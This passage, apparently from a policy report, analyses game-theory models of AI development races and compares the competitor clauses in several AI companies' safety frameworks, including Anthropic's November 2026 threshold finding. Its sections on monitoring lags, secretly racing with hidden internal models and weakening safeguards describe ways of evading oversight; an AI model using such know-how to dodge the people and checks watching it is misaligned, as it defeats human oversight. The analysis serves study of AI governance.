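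### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan proposes making unsafe deployment more expensive for the leader alone. A planner that cared about both players would count both their losses, so in the example with D = 100, the planner would deploy only for a prize above about 32. The leader would apply the same standard if it faced an extra liability of 2D in a catastrophe, which is 200 in this example.

Nobody could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, as Tan acknowledges, but a smaller liability would still help. In the example, a liability of 50 would raise the prize needed for deployment from 10 to about 15.6. Companies would also have to count the losses of everyone outside the race, which this two-player calculation leaves out.

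Courts might not exist after the worst disasters, so Tan suggests that the leader deposit the money in advance and forfeit it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. This makes the proposal more practical than it appears under the 2D rule, where the leader pays only after a catastrophe, which has a 10 percent chance in the example. If the leader were certain to lose its deposit, a deposit of 20 would deter it as much as a liability of 200. The scheme would then depend on whether the certifier could recognise an unsafe system.

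The other remedy is to give the follower part of the prize, for instance through a windfall clause like the one in the previous section. In the example, the follower would need about 34 percent of the prize if each player lost 100 in a catastrophe, and about 48 percent if each lost 1,000. At 50 percent, coming first would have no advantage. Tan recommends combining the two remedies, because a player that expects to lose everything by coming second might accept even a large penalty.

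### When companies stop by themselves

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh are more hopeful that danger can slow a race. In the model in their July 2026 paper, *Racing to Ruin*, two companies advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A disaster would permanently end both companies' profits, but it can happen only while at least one is still advancing. If both stop, they keep their profits.

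A company deciding whether to continue compares the proportional gain in its profits from a little more progress with the hazard rate. If another step would permanently raise profits by 5 percent, the company continues when the step has a 3 percent chance of ending them and stops when the chance is 6 percent.

The gain from another step depends on what the rival does, so the paper uses this rule to find limits on how far the companies go:

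- **Upper limit.** Two level companies go no further than the point where the gain equals the hazard, even if each assumes that its rival will stand still. A company that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop and will then prefer to stop too.
- **Lower limit.** At least one company goes as far as a company would if its rival had never advanced at all.

In one of the paper's examples, the hazard starts at 0.2 per unit of progress and grows by about half with each unit. A company level with its rival gains 0.8 per unit, 0.3 from better technology and 0.5 from a larger market share. The upper limit is about 3.5 units, where the hazard reaches 0.8, and the lower limit is about 1.9 units.

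Companies that follow these stopping rules still face a high risk of disaster. In the example, the probability of disaster is about 44 percent if they stop at the lower limit and 78 percent if they stop at the upper one. The companies accept far more risk than society would because they weigh a disaster only against their own profits.

### Detection speed and trust

Companies stop at the upper limit only if they can see each other stop. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that learn of a rival's stop after a random delay. In their example, the companies would already both like to stop together. If we read the unit of time as a year, stopping together is worth 10 times current annual profits, while racing forever is worth about 1.2 times.

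If news that a company has stopped takes more than 15 years to arrive on average, racing forever is an equilibrium, though the companies stop in other equilibria. If the news arrives faster than that on average, they eventually stop in every equilibrium. The 15-year limit is surprisingly long, given that a race in this example lasts only about a year on average before disaster. It is so long because stopping together is worth much more than racing, so even a small chance of the news arriving in time is enough reason to stop first.

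Each company would still rather stop second, because it can advance a little further after its rival stops. Faster detection reduces this advantage, so the companies overshoot the upper limit by less.

The outlook is worse if a company doubts that its rival would ever stop. The table uses the same example, with an average detection delay of two years.

| Chance, in each company's view, that its rival is willing to stop | What happens |
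|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Nobody ever stops |
| About 9% to 17% | Willing companies may all stop at once, or nobody may ever stop |
| Above about 17% | Two willing companies probably stop |

At a 50 percent chance, two willing companies race forever in at most 4 percent of cases. These thresholds are low because stopping together is very valuable in the example, so they are not evidence that real companies need little trust.

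Faster detection can keep companies from stopping when trust is low. If each company sees only an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop, both can agree to stop at once when the average delay in detecting that a rival has stopped is longer than about 2.3 years. When the delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, each is tempted to carry on until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so neither stops. When the delay is less than about seven months, a company can risk stopping first because a willing rival will find out quickly enough to follow.

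Tan finds a different danger in monitoring. A leader with reliable news that its rival is far behind can take its time, but a laggard that learns the leader is almost ready may deploy an unsafe system before it loses everything. Tan proposes combining monitoring with prize-sharing, so that the laggard has less to lose.

### When companies can slow down and speed up

Real companies can pause and resume, and Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026) allows for this. In the model, each company chooses a speed from zero to one, while safety advances at a fixed speed g. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced company is ahead of safety. If that company pauses, the danger continues until safety catches up.

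A company's profits grow at a rate of α times its own speed and shrink at β times its rival's speed. Suppose two companies are level with each other and with safety. If both race at speed 1, their profits grow at α − β. If both pace at speed g, their profits grow at g × (α − β) and they face no danger. Racing together adds (1 − g) × (α − β) to their growth, so both prefer pacing if the hazard is higher than this gain.

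A company may still fear that its rival will race no matter what the company does. The company would then lose (1 − g) × α in growth by pacing alone, because it would slow its own progress without slowing its rival's. If the hazard is higher than that loss, pacing for a while is still worthwhile. The two cut-offs divide the hazard into three ranges. For α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1.

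| Effective hazard | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 1 | Only pacing |

The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would give a race from the safety threshold the same value as the actual risks do. If the danger doesn't depend on how far ahead of safety a company is, the effective hazard equals that danger.

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. In the paper's example, the effective hazard is 0.9 and one company has a small lead. If the rival will race regardless, the leader gets 0.345 times its initial profit rate from racing and 0.340 times from pacing until the rival catches up, so it races. If the rival will start pacing once the two are level, the leader does better by pacing from the start.

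Faster safety progress makes pacing easier because a company gives up less by keeping to it. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cut-offs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Safety research can therefore help slow a race as well as make each system safer. In the previous section's risk-compensation model, however, it can lead companies to use more dangerous systems.

### How long a lead can stay hidden

Pacing becomes harder if a company can race in secret. In the paper's version with hidden progress, a new model stays internal for a time L, the monitoring lag, before the company deploys it and the rival can see it. If a company cheats, its rival keeps pacing until it notices, then races. By then the cheating company has a lead of (1 − g) × L, which it keeps permanently.

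Cheating pays if its value exceeds that of honest pacing. In this example, the discount rate is 3, α, β and g are still 2, 1 and 0.5, and λ (lambda) is the constant hazard. Under honest pacing, profits grow at 0.5 without danger, so its value per unit of initial profit is 1 ÷ (3 − 0.5) = 0.4.

The value of cheating, B(L), has two parts. Until the rival notices, the cheat's profits grow at α − βg = 1.5, while discounting and danger together reduce their value at a rate of 3 + λ. The value of each moment's profit therefore falls at a rate of 1.5 + λ. After the rival starts racing, profits grow at only α − β = 1, so the value falls at 2 + λ. Adding up both periods gives

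B(L) = (1 − e^(−(1.5 + λ)L)) ÷ (1.5 + λ) + e^(−(1.5 + λ)L) ÷ (2 + λ)

Setting B(L) equal to 0.4 and rearranging gives the longest lag at which cheating does not pay:

L = −ln(0.8 × (1 − λ) × (2 + λ)) ÷ (1.5 + λ)

At a hazard of 0.9, the number inside the logarithm is 0.8 × 0.1 × 2.9 = 0.232. Its negative logarithm is 1.46, and dividing by 2.4 gives a lag of 0.61 time units. At a hazard of 0.6, the number is 0.832, its negative logarithm is 0.184, and dividing by 2.1 gives a lag of 0.09 time units.

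| Hazard (λ) | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1 or more | Any |

Cutting the hazard by a third, from 0.9 to 0.6, shortens the longest workable lag to about a seventh of its length. A developer unsure how dangerous its system is will therefore be unsure how closely to watch its rival. If the lag is 0.3 and the hazard could be 0.6 or 0.9, the developer could learn whether pacing can last from better evidence about safety, but not from better evidence about the rival's plans.

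The same formulas give the longest pause that companies will accept once they are already ahead of safety. During a pause, profits stay level while the danger continues. At a hazard of 0.9, a pause of length T followed by pacing is worth

(1 − e^(−3.9T)) ÷ 3.9 + 0.4 × e^(−3.9T)

Racing is worth 1 ÷ 2.9, or 0.345. Waiting is worth the same when T is about 0.12, so two evenly matched companies will pause only if safety can catch up within 0.12 time units, and otherwise both will race. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit is 0.04. A pause therefore becomes harder to sustain the longer companies delay it.

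These time units have no fixed length. If one unit is ten years, the discount rate is 30 percent a year and the hazards of 0.9 and 0.6 are 9 and 6 percent a year. At the higher hazard, the longest lag is then about six years and the longest pause about 15 months. At the lower hazard, the longest lag is about ten and a half months and the longest pause about four and a half months. If profits, discounting and danger all move five times as fast, all these times shrink to a fifth, and the longest lag at the lower hazard is only about two months.

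In this calculation, hidden systems neither earn profits nor cause harm until the company deploys them. In reality, they can cause harm before deployment, which could make secret racing less attractive, but they can also speed up research, which would make a secret lead grow faster.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators, such as METR, to shorten the lag. An evaluator would have to report the capabilities of a company's internal systems soon enough for the rival to respond. Companies could also use such reports to check each other under an agreement to pace, which a later section discusses.

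### Why the models disagree about danger

Tan finds that a larger disaster does not deter anyone, while Fudenberg and Koh find that danger can stop a race. They disagree because they assume different things about what happens when one company holds back.

In Tan's comparison, if a player does not lead, its rival does and deploys an equally dangerous system. Holding back does not change the shared danger, so the danger cannot be a reason to hold back. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, a company that stops can get its rival to stop too, which ends the danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader that slows down reduces the danger immediately, at least until its rival catches up. Roussel and colleagues also find that danger can deter, and in their model a state that pauses may still win and so prevent the catastrophe.

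Tan's example shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose that if the developer holds back, the rival also holds back with probability a, and both get 0. Otherwise the rival deploys. With D = 100, leading is worth −5.5 and holding back is worth −10 × (1 − a), so holding back is better if a is above 45 percent. With D = 1,000, holding back is better if a is above 4.5 percent. A larger disaster therefore strongly deters deployment if there is any real chance that the rival will respond by holding back too, but it has no effect if a is zero.

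Tan deliberately leaves out this possibility. RAND's prisoner's dilemma paper found that states may cooperate when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first, but Tan replies that the paper describes the choice before a race begins. Once the race is under way, Tan argues, a player should expect its rival to keep accelerating. That may be true of some rivals, but the cancellation in the formulas cannot prove how rivals will behave. Tan also leaves calculating the value of waiting for a safer moment to deploy for later work.

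It also matters whether the danger ends when development ends. In an extension of *Racing to Ruin*, the danger continues after everyone has stopped, at whatever level it has reached. Companies then compare the gain from further progress with

increase in hazard from further progress ÷ (discount rate + current hazard)

If the hazard is high but no longer rising, this threshold is zero and nobody stops, just as in Tan's model. Suppose the discount rate is 0.1 and each unit of progress raises the hazard by 0.03. If the current hazard is 0.05, companies stop once the proportional gain in profits falls to 0.03 ÷ (0.1 + 0.05) = 0.2. If it is 0.2, they continue until the gain falls to 0.03 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.1. Companies that already face a high hazard have less future profit to protect, so they are more willing to increase the hazard further.

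### Which model fits a particular race

A developer can look for several signs that its own restraint would reduce the shared danger.

| What to observe | Supports Tan's result | Supports Fudenberg and Koh's |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's schedule after another company delays | The rival keeps to it or speeds up | The rival delays too |
| Time the rival needs to confirm a pause | Longer than it can afford to wait | Short, for example because evaluators report often |
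| Danger after development stops | Stays high, for example because many people already have the system | Falls as development stops or safety catches up |
| What the second company gets | Almost nothing | A large share of the market |
| The rival's reaction to new evidence of danger | Carries on as before | Tests for longer or limits access |

The rival's schedule is the most direct evidence of whether it is responding to the developer's pause, but it is easy to misread. A rival that postpones its launch after the developer does may have run into technical trouble. As with safety warnings, the developer would need to compare the schedule with the rival's earlier plans, or see the same response several times, to tell whether the pause caused the delay. A rival that carries on may not have noticed the pause or believed it, so the developer should check how visible the pause was before concluding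 that the rival would never respond.

Executives' statements are weaker evidence. *Racing to Ruin* reports that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Hassabis replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These answers fit the middle range of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which companies prefer to pace together but will race if they expect others to. However, neither man gave up anything by saying this, and an executive whose company intended to race could have given the same answers.

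As with marginal risk, the amount of danger that a developer's own delay would remove can differ between misuse and loss of control. The developer should therefore estimate the two separately before deciding how long to wait.

When the signs conflict, a short pause can provide evidence of how the rival will respond. The developer could let outsiders verify the pause, record beforehand how it expects the rival to respond, and decide after a month or two whether to continue. This makes most sense when the developer has a comfortable lead and can use the time for safety work, because the pause is then useful even if the rival does not respond.

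## What company policies allow when a rival is less careful

A developer may already have promised how it will act if a rival is less careful. Several AI companies have competitor clauses in their safety frameworks, which work as decision rules. Each clause sets a trigger, a standard of proof and what the company may do once both are met. It also sets a default, which is what the company must do when it cannot tell how careful its rival is. Companies often cannot tell, so the default can matter more than the trigger.

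### From an emergency exception to a conditional promise

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions substantially only in an extreme emergency. A clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, would have to be developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely soon, and AI would have to be helpful in stopping it. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments, and would explain its case publicly as far as possible.

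The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy had a much broader clause. Under it, the company could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would add little to the risk in that situation. If it did lower its safeguards, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

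Suppose a rival released a model that could help novices make a known biological weapon, with filters that anyone could evade. To use the 2023 exception, Anthropic would have needed to believe that a global catastrophe was imminent. To use the 2024 clause, it would only have needed to judge that the rival posed a serious risk and that Anthropic would add little to that risk. It could also have used the 2024 clause before the rival's release, based on a forecast.

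Few readers would have noticed the change, since the clause is not among the dozen or so notable changes that Anthropic's changelog lists for October 2024. The summary in the May 2025 version still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without "measures that will keep risks below acceptable levels". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider from February 2026, says the policy had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise.

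Until it rewrote its policy in February 2026, Anthropic had a strict requirement with an exception for careless rivals. It now separates the plans it expects to carry out regardless of what other companies do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It promises to delay for the sake of the stricter standard only in certain competitive situations. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats one executive's explanation from TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

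Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1 added a statement that the company might pause even when no competitor commitment required it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, as the current policy.

### The three scenarios in Appendix A

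Appendix A of version 3.4 sets out what Anthropic promises to do in three situations. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

| Scenario | Evidence needed | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic in the lead** | It has a highly capable model or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
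| **Competitors with strong safety measures** | Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| **General improvement** | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at comparable or lower effort or cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

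In the first scenario, Anthropic promises to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, but it can stop delaying as soon as it no longer believes its lead is significant. It does not define a significant lead. Suppose it is six months ahead and needs five months of safety work to make its argument, and its lead shrinks by a month for each month it delays. If a three-month lead is no longer significant, the promise ends after three months, with two months of work left. If a one-month lead is still significant, Anthropic has just enough time to finish.

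The second scenario requires evidence about every competitor with a similar model, because it does not apply to Anthropic if even one of them is careless. If Anthropic is 90 percent sure that each of four such competitors has adequate safety measures, and the four judgments are independent, it can be only about 66 percent sure that all four do.

Neither promise to delay therefore applies to a developer with a careless rival close behind it. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix does not cover, but this leaves the decision to the company.

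In the first scenario, doubt about the safety of Anthropic's own model is a reason to delay, because the company must make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Doubt about rivals has the opposite effect and removes the duty to delay. If Anthropic thinks there is a 70 percent chance that nobody else will soon have a comparable model, it probably has a comfortable lead, but 70 percent is hardly clear evidence, so it has not promised to delay.

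A careless rival calls for stronger protection in one respect. For the most capable models, Anthropic recommends that companies secure their weights against the strongest plausible attackers who are outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Members of such a regime need not treat one another as threats, so a rival that refuses to join makes the recommended security stricter. Its refusal also makes it less likely that Anthropic is bound to follow the recommendation.

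### Who approves an argument from marginal risk

Anthropic must explain in its Risk Reports whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. Staff experts draft a report, and colleagues look for gaps in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy. They normally inform the Board and the Trust afterward.

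When Anthropic relies on marginal risk in an industry it considers dangerous, it has to provide extra analysis. Besides the comparison with competitors, it has to describe the benefits of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier, and report what it did to make the public aware of the danger and to encourage regulation. The analysis has to cover every model in the report, though Anthropic can treat similar models together.

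When marginal risk plays a major role in a decision, the Board and the Trust must approve it. This is a stronger check than the 2024 clause contained, because two bodies outside day-to-day management can refuse. However, Anthropic does not define a "major role", and the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for judgment calls about what the policy means. The officer is also one of the two people who have the final say when this approval isn't required, and can therefore influence whether it is required.

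Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every release. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but it has not specified whether the Board and the Trust must approve this analysis when it depends on a comparison with rivals. A company in a close race is likely to make some of its hardest decisions between reports.

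Outside review can also arrive late. Anthropic must obtain it when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the overall risk, or when the Trust asks for it. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the Board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The Board could approve the report before reading their comments, although Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished first.

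Under version 3.4, Anthropic plans to keep its existing protections or stronger ones, whatever its rivals do, for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. These protections include filters on a model's inputs and outputs that are at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", and controls on which users are exempt from the filters. The 2024 clause would have allowed Anthropic to lower such protections in response to a careless rival. To do so now, it would have to depart from its published plan or amend the policy. The Board must approve any amendment in consultation with the Trust, and Anthropic must publish it by the day it takes effect.

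### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, has a clause closer to Anthropic's of 2024. It applies if another developer creates or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, such as biology or cybersecurity, if it meets four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
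- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

The first condition sets a safer default than Anthropic's appendix does. If OpenAI cannot find out whether its rival has comparable safeguards, it has to keep its own. It also has to keep them if it only expects the rival to launch, because it must confirm that the launch has happened. OpenAI will usually find it hardest to confirm that the rival's safeguards are weak.

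The fourth condition requires only that OpenAI's safeguards stay stronger than the rival's, so the minimum falls if the rival weakens its own. If OpenAI's filters stopped 95 percent of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 20 percent, this condition alone would let OpenAI drop to 21 percent. If the rival then removed its filters, OpenAI could go lower still. The limit on overall risk has to prevent this, but OpenAI does not say how large an increase would be meaningful. In one row of the earlier worked example, the increase is 0.75 percentage points. One executive might call that negligible next to the rival's 4 percent, while another might see it as a large increase in the chance of a catastrophe.

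The word "comparable" also leaves room for judgment. OpenAI gives no method for deciding whether different kinds of safeguards, such as refusals and customer checks, are equivalent. A developer that compared only refusals would conclude that a company relying on customer checks was careless.

OpenAI's clause sets a stricter standard of proof than Anthropic's current policy, but it has no special approval procedure. An internal safety group advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision, and the board can reverse it. Anthropic's approval process is stricter, because two bodies must approve a decision that depends heavily on marginal risk before the report is final.

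### Clauses that work through the threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets a general condition instead of a list of requirements. Google DeepMind argues that some protections are much less valuable to society if only one company adopts them. It therefore recommends these protections to the whole industry, and its own adoption of them may depend on whether other relevant companies adopt them too. Anthropic took a similar position a year later, but Google DeepMind's framework lacks scenarios that would let an outsider tell when the company considers itself bound.

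Meta, Microsoft and Amazon consider other companies' systems earlier, when they assess how dangerous a model is. Under its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), Meta assesses whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome that nobody could achieve with existing tools and resources. Microsoft compares its model with what is already available, and Amazon's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks refer to material help beyond what publicly available research or tools provide.

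Under wording like this, a careless rival's release can change whether a company's model reaches a risk threshold, even if the company lowers no safeguard. Suppose Meta finished a model that could guide a small group through building a biological weapon. If nothing else could do so, the model would reach Meta's most serious risk level. But if a rival had released an equally helpful model the week before, Meta could argue that its own did not uniquely enable the attack. It might then conclude that the model had not reached the threshold and that there was no exception to announce, so outsiders would see no public decision to relax safeguards.

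The table compares the clauses. The last column groups four companies because none of their 2025 frameworks has a separate procedure for comparisons with competitors.

| | Anthropic, October 2024 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | A careless rival is close, so neither promise to delay applies | Others do not adopt similar protections (Google DeepMind), or existing tools already give similar help (the other three) |
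| **Proof required** | Anthropic's judgment | Rigorous confirmation | None to be free of the promises; clear or strong evidence to be bound by them | No separate standard |
| **What may be lowered** | Required safeguards | Required safeguards in the same area of capability | Nothing directly, but the industry-wide standard does not bind | Which protections the company adopts, or how it rates its model |
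| **Floor** | None stated | More protective than the rival, with no meaningful rise in overall risk | Anthropic's own plans, including its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons | None tied to the comparison |
| **Disclosure** | The overall risk from AI | The change, and information comparing the safeguards | Extra analysis in a Risk Report if industry-wide risk is high | None tied to the comparison |
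| **Approval** | No special procedure | No special procedure; the board can reverse a decision | Board and Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | No special procedure |

These documents change often, so anyone relying on a clause should check that it was in force when the company made its decision. If the company amended its framework shortly before a release, they should also compare the old and new versions and consider the reasons it gave for the change.

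### What Anthropic's November finding sets in motion

The scenarios in Appendix A stopped being purely hypothetical on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic said it had met the threshold for automated research, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Eight days earlier, it had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces this change through the company's filings for its sale of shares.

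A company can reach this threshold in two ways. Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. Or the company could observe or expect AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as in the best extended period it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

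"Twice as fast" here means two years of progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing power would normally give a ninefold improvement in a year, doubling the rate would give about an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity might not achieve this, because twice the research effort does not always produce twice the progress.

Anthropic has changed its definition of "highly capable" several times. In February, a model had to be able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In July, Anthropic excluded the case in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, so that the overall rate of progress stays steady. A company could therefore rely heavily on AI to do its research without having a "highly capable" model, and the first two scenarios would not apply to it.

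The evidence was close to the threshold before November. Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though METR agreed that their catastrophic risk was low. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted figures, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. A model's status under Appendix A could depend on a difference of 0.03, which is too small to mean much in an uncertain estimate.

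Outsiders have less evidence for judging the November finding because it rests on forecasts. Anthropic has not said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from describing forecasts for future models, among other material. Anthropic says the redactions remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave readers unable to check the finding that activates the company's strongest promises.

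Anthropic may not even have a "highly capable" model. In the documentation for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic says it does not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". That assessment and the finding can both be true, because the definition refers to a model that crosses the threshold, whereas the finding is about the company's overall pace. The first scenario also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", and a company that expects its next models to double the pace of research probably meets that condition. Someone at Anthropic could still argue that "imminently" means weeks and that the model in question is many months away.

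If the finding does count, the next question is whether Anthropic is in the lead, which requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The public evidence suggests otherwise. Amodei himself says US frontier companies are no more than a few months apart in most cases, and anonymous insiders say OpenAI also has internal models far stronger than its public ones. Still, the threshold concerns how fast a company is improving, and two companies with equal scores on ordinary tests could be accelerating at very different rates.

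Studying each rival as METR studied Anthropic would provide better evidence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic's internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI was probably a large part of the reason. Similar studies of OpenAI and Google could show whether either was near the same threshold. They would have to be recent, because a company can accelerate considerably within the monitoring lag.

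The second scenario looks no more likely. Anthropic would need strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That would be hard to show for OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident and employees' reported doubts about the strongest internal models. OpenAI may have fixed such problems since, but Anthropic would need positive evidence that it had. If "soon" means within a year, the scenario might also include Chinese developers, and Anthropic probably knows less about their safeguards.

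The table shows how different findings about rivals would change the answer, assuming Anthropic has a highly capable model or will have one very soon.

| What the evidence shows | What Appendix A requires |
|---|---|
| No rival will have a comparable model for a year | A strong argument that the risk is contained, or delay |
| Two rivals soon will, and both can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | Safeguards at least as good as theirs, or delay |
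| Two rivals soon will, and one of them cannot make such an argument | No delay |
| Nobody can tell how close the rivals are or how careful | No delay |

Based on the public evidence, Anthropic is in one of the last two rows. The third scenario could still apply because it does not depend on the threshold. For example, if OpenAI had a filter that missed far fewer biological questions and cost about the same to run, Anthropic would have to make a significant effort to match it, but could keep releasing models while it did so.

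Other parts of the policy apply even if none of the scenarios does. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to carry out ambitious security projects, keep records of all critical AI development, and systematically test its models' alignment. It wants its staff to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find flaws. It must also discuss in its Risk Reports whether it meets the tougher standard it recommends to the industry. That standard includes a strong argument that even a malicious insider with full access, up to the chief executive, would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe.

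Anthropic can therefore continue without meeting the industry-wide standard, and without breaking the law or its own policy, as long as it admits that it isn't meeting the standard. If its main reason for continuing is what its rivals are doing, the Board and the Trust have to approve. If it concludes that the absolute risk is low, as it did for its July models, it doesn't need their explicit approval. The most important judgment may be whether the risk is high, and Anthropic makes that judgment itself.

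Anthropic postponed training in November, but its policy lets it pause in any of the scenarios, so outsiders cannot tell from the postponement which one it believes it is in. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. In its roadmap of 19 October, it promises a separate framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The next Risk Report is due by February. Outsiders should check which scenario Anthropic believes applies, the date and source of its evidence about each rival, and whether the Board and the Trust approved the report or only received it.

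## Deciding whether to commit in advance, alone or with rivals

A developer can commit to a course of action before it knows how dangerous its next system will be or how close its rivals are. Committing early reduces its flexibility, but is worthwhile if it changes what rivals do or keeps the developer from making a worse choice under pressure.

| Kind of commitment | Example | What the developer must know about rivals | What happens if a rival is careless |
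|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional** | "We stop at this threshold until our safeguards pass an outside test" | Nothing | The developer stops and the rival goes ahead |
| **Conditional on rivals** | "We stop if they do" | Whether each rival has really stopped | The developer may continue |
| **Disclosure only** | "We publish the risk and our reasons for going ahead" | Nothing, unless its reasons depend on rivals | The developer may continue, and the public learns how dangerous it thinks that is |

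### When a promise changes a rival's behaviour

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up options. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so an enemy that hoped to scare it off may not attack. This works only if the enemy sees the bridge burn before deciding whether to attack, and if the army cannot quickly rebuild it.

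Whether a binding promise to be careful helps a developer depends on the game. In the earlier stag hunt, a company gets 3 if both are careful and 2 if it alone is careless, so if the developer promises to be careful, its rival does best to be careful too. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a company that is careless alone gets 4, so the rival does best to be careless. The developer then gets 0, less than the 1 it would get if both were careless.

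A developer may not know which game it is in, because it cannot see its rival's payoffs. Suppose both companies would be careless without a promise. If s is the probability that the game is a stag hunt, an unconditional promise gives the developer an expected payoff of 3s, compared with 1 for making no promise. The promise is worthwhile if s is above one third.

A conditional promise can work even in the prisoner's dilemma. If the developer promises to be careful only if its rival is, and keeps its word, the rival gets 3 by being careful and 1 otherwise. But once the rival has been careful, the developer could get 4 by breaking its promise. If the rival thinks the developer will keep the promise with probability q, being careful is worth 3q to the rival on average, so it will be careful only if q is above one third. The developer must also be able to see whether the rival is being careful.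 And if both companies say "we stop if you do", each may wait for the other, so they need to agree on a date to stop.

By Schelling's logic, a company can also gain by committing to act recklessly. In the first section's example, two companies that both released early might get only 1 each, while a company that finished testing when its rival released early got 2. If one company credibly committed to releasing early, its rival would finish testing, because 2 is better than 1, and the committed company would get 8. If both companies made that commitment, each would get 1.

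These payoffs reflect only the companies' interests. In the earlier total-risk example, waiting cut total risk by 1.46 percentage points even when the rival's plans did not change. An unconditional promise to wait can therefore make the world safer even if the developer loses its position, unless the lost influence would have reduced later risks by more.

### Promises that a company can revise at will

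If a developer can rewrite its promise whenever it likes, a rival has little reason to rely on it, so the promise may not change what the rival does. The developer also gives up little by making the promise, and may not be restrained by it, because the developer can drop it when keeping it becomes too burdensome.

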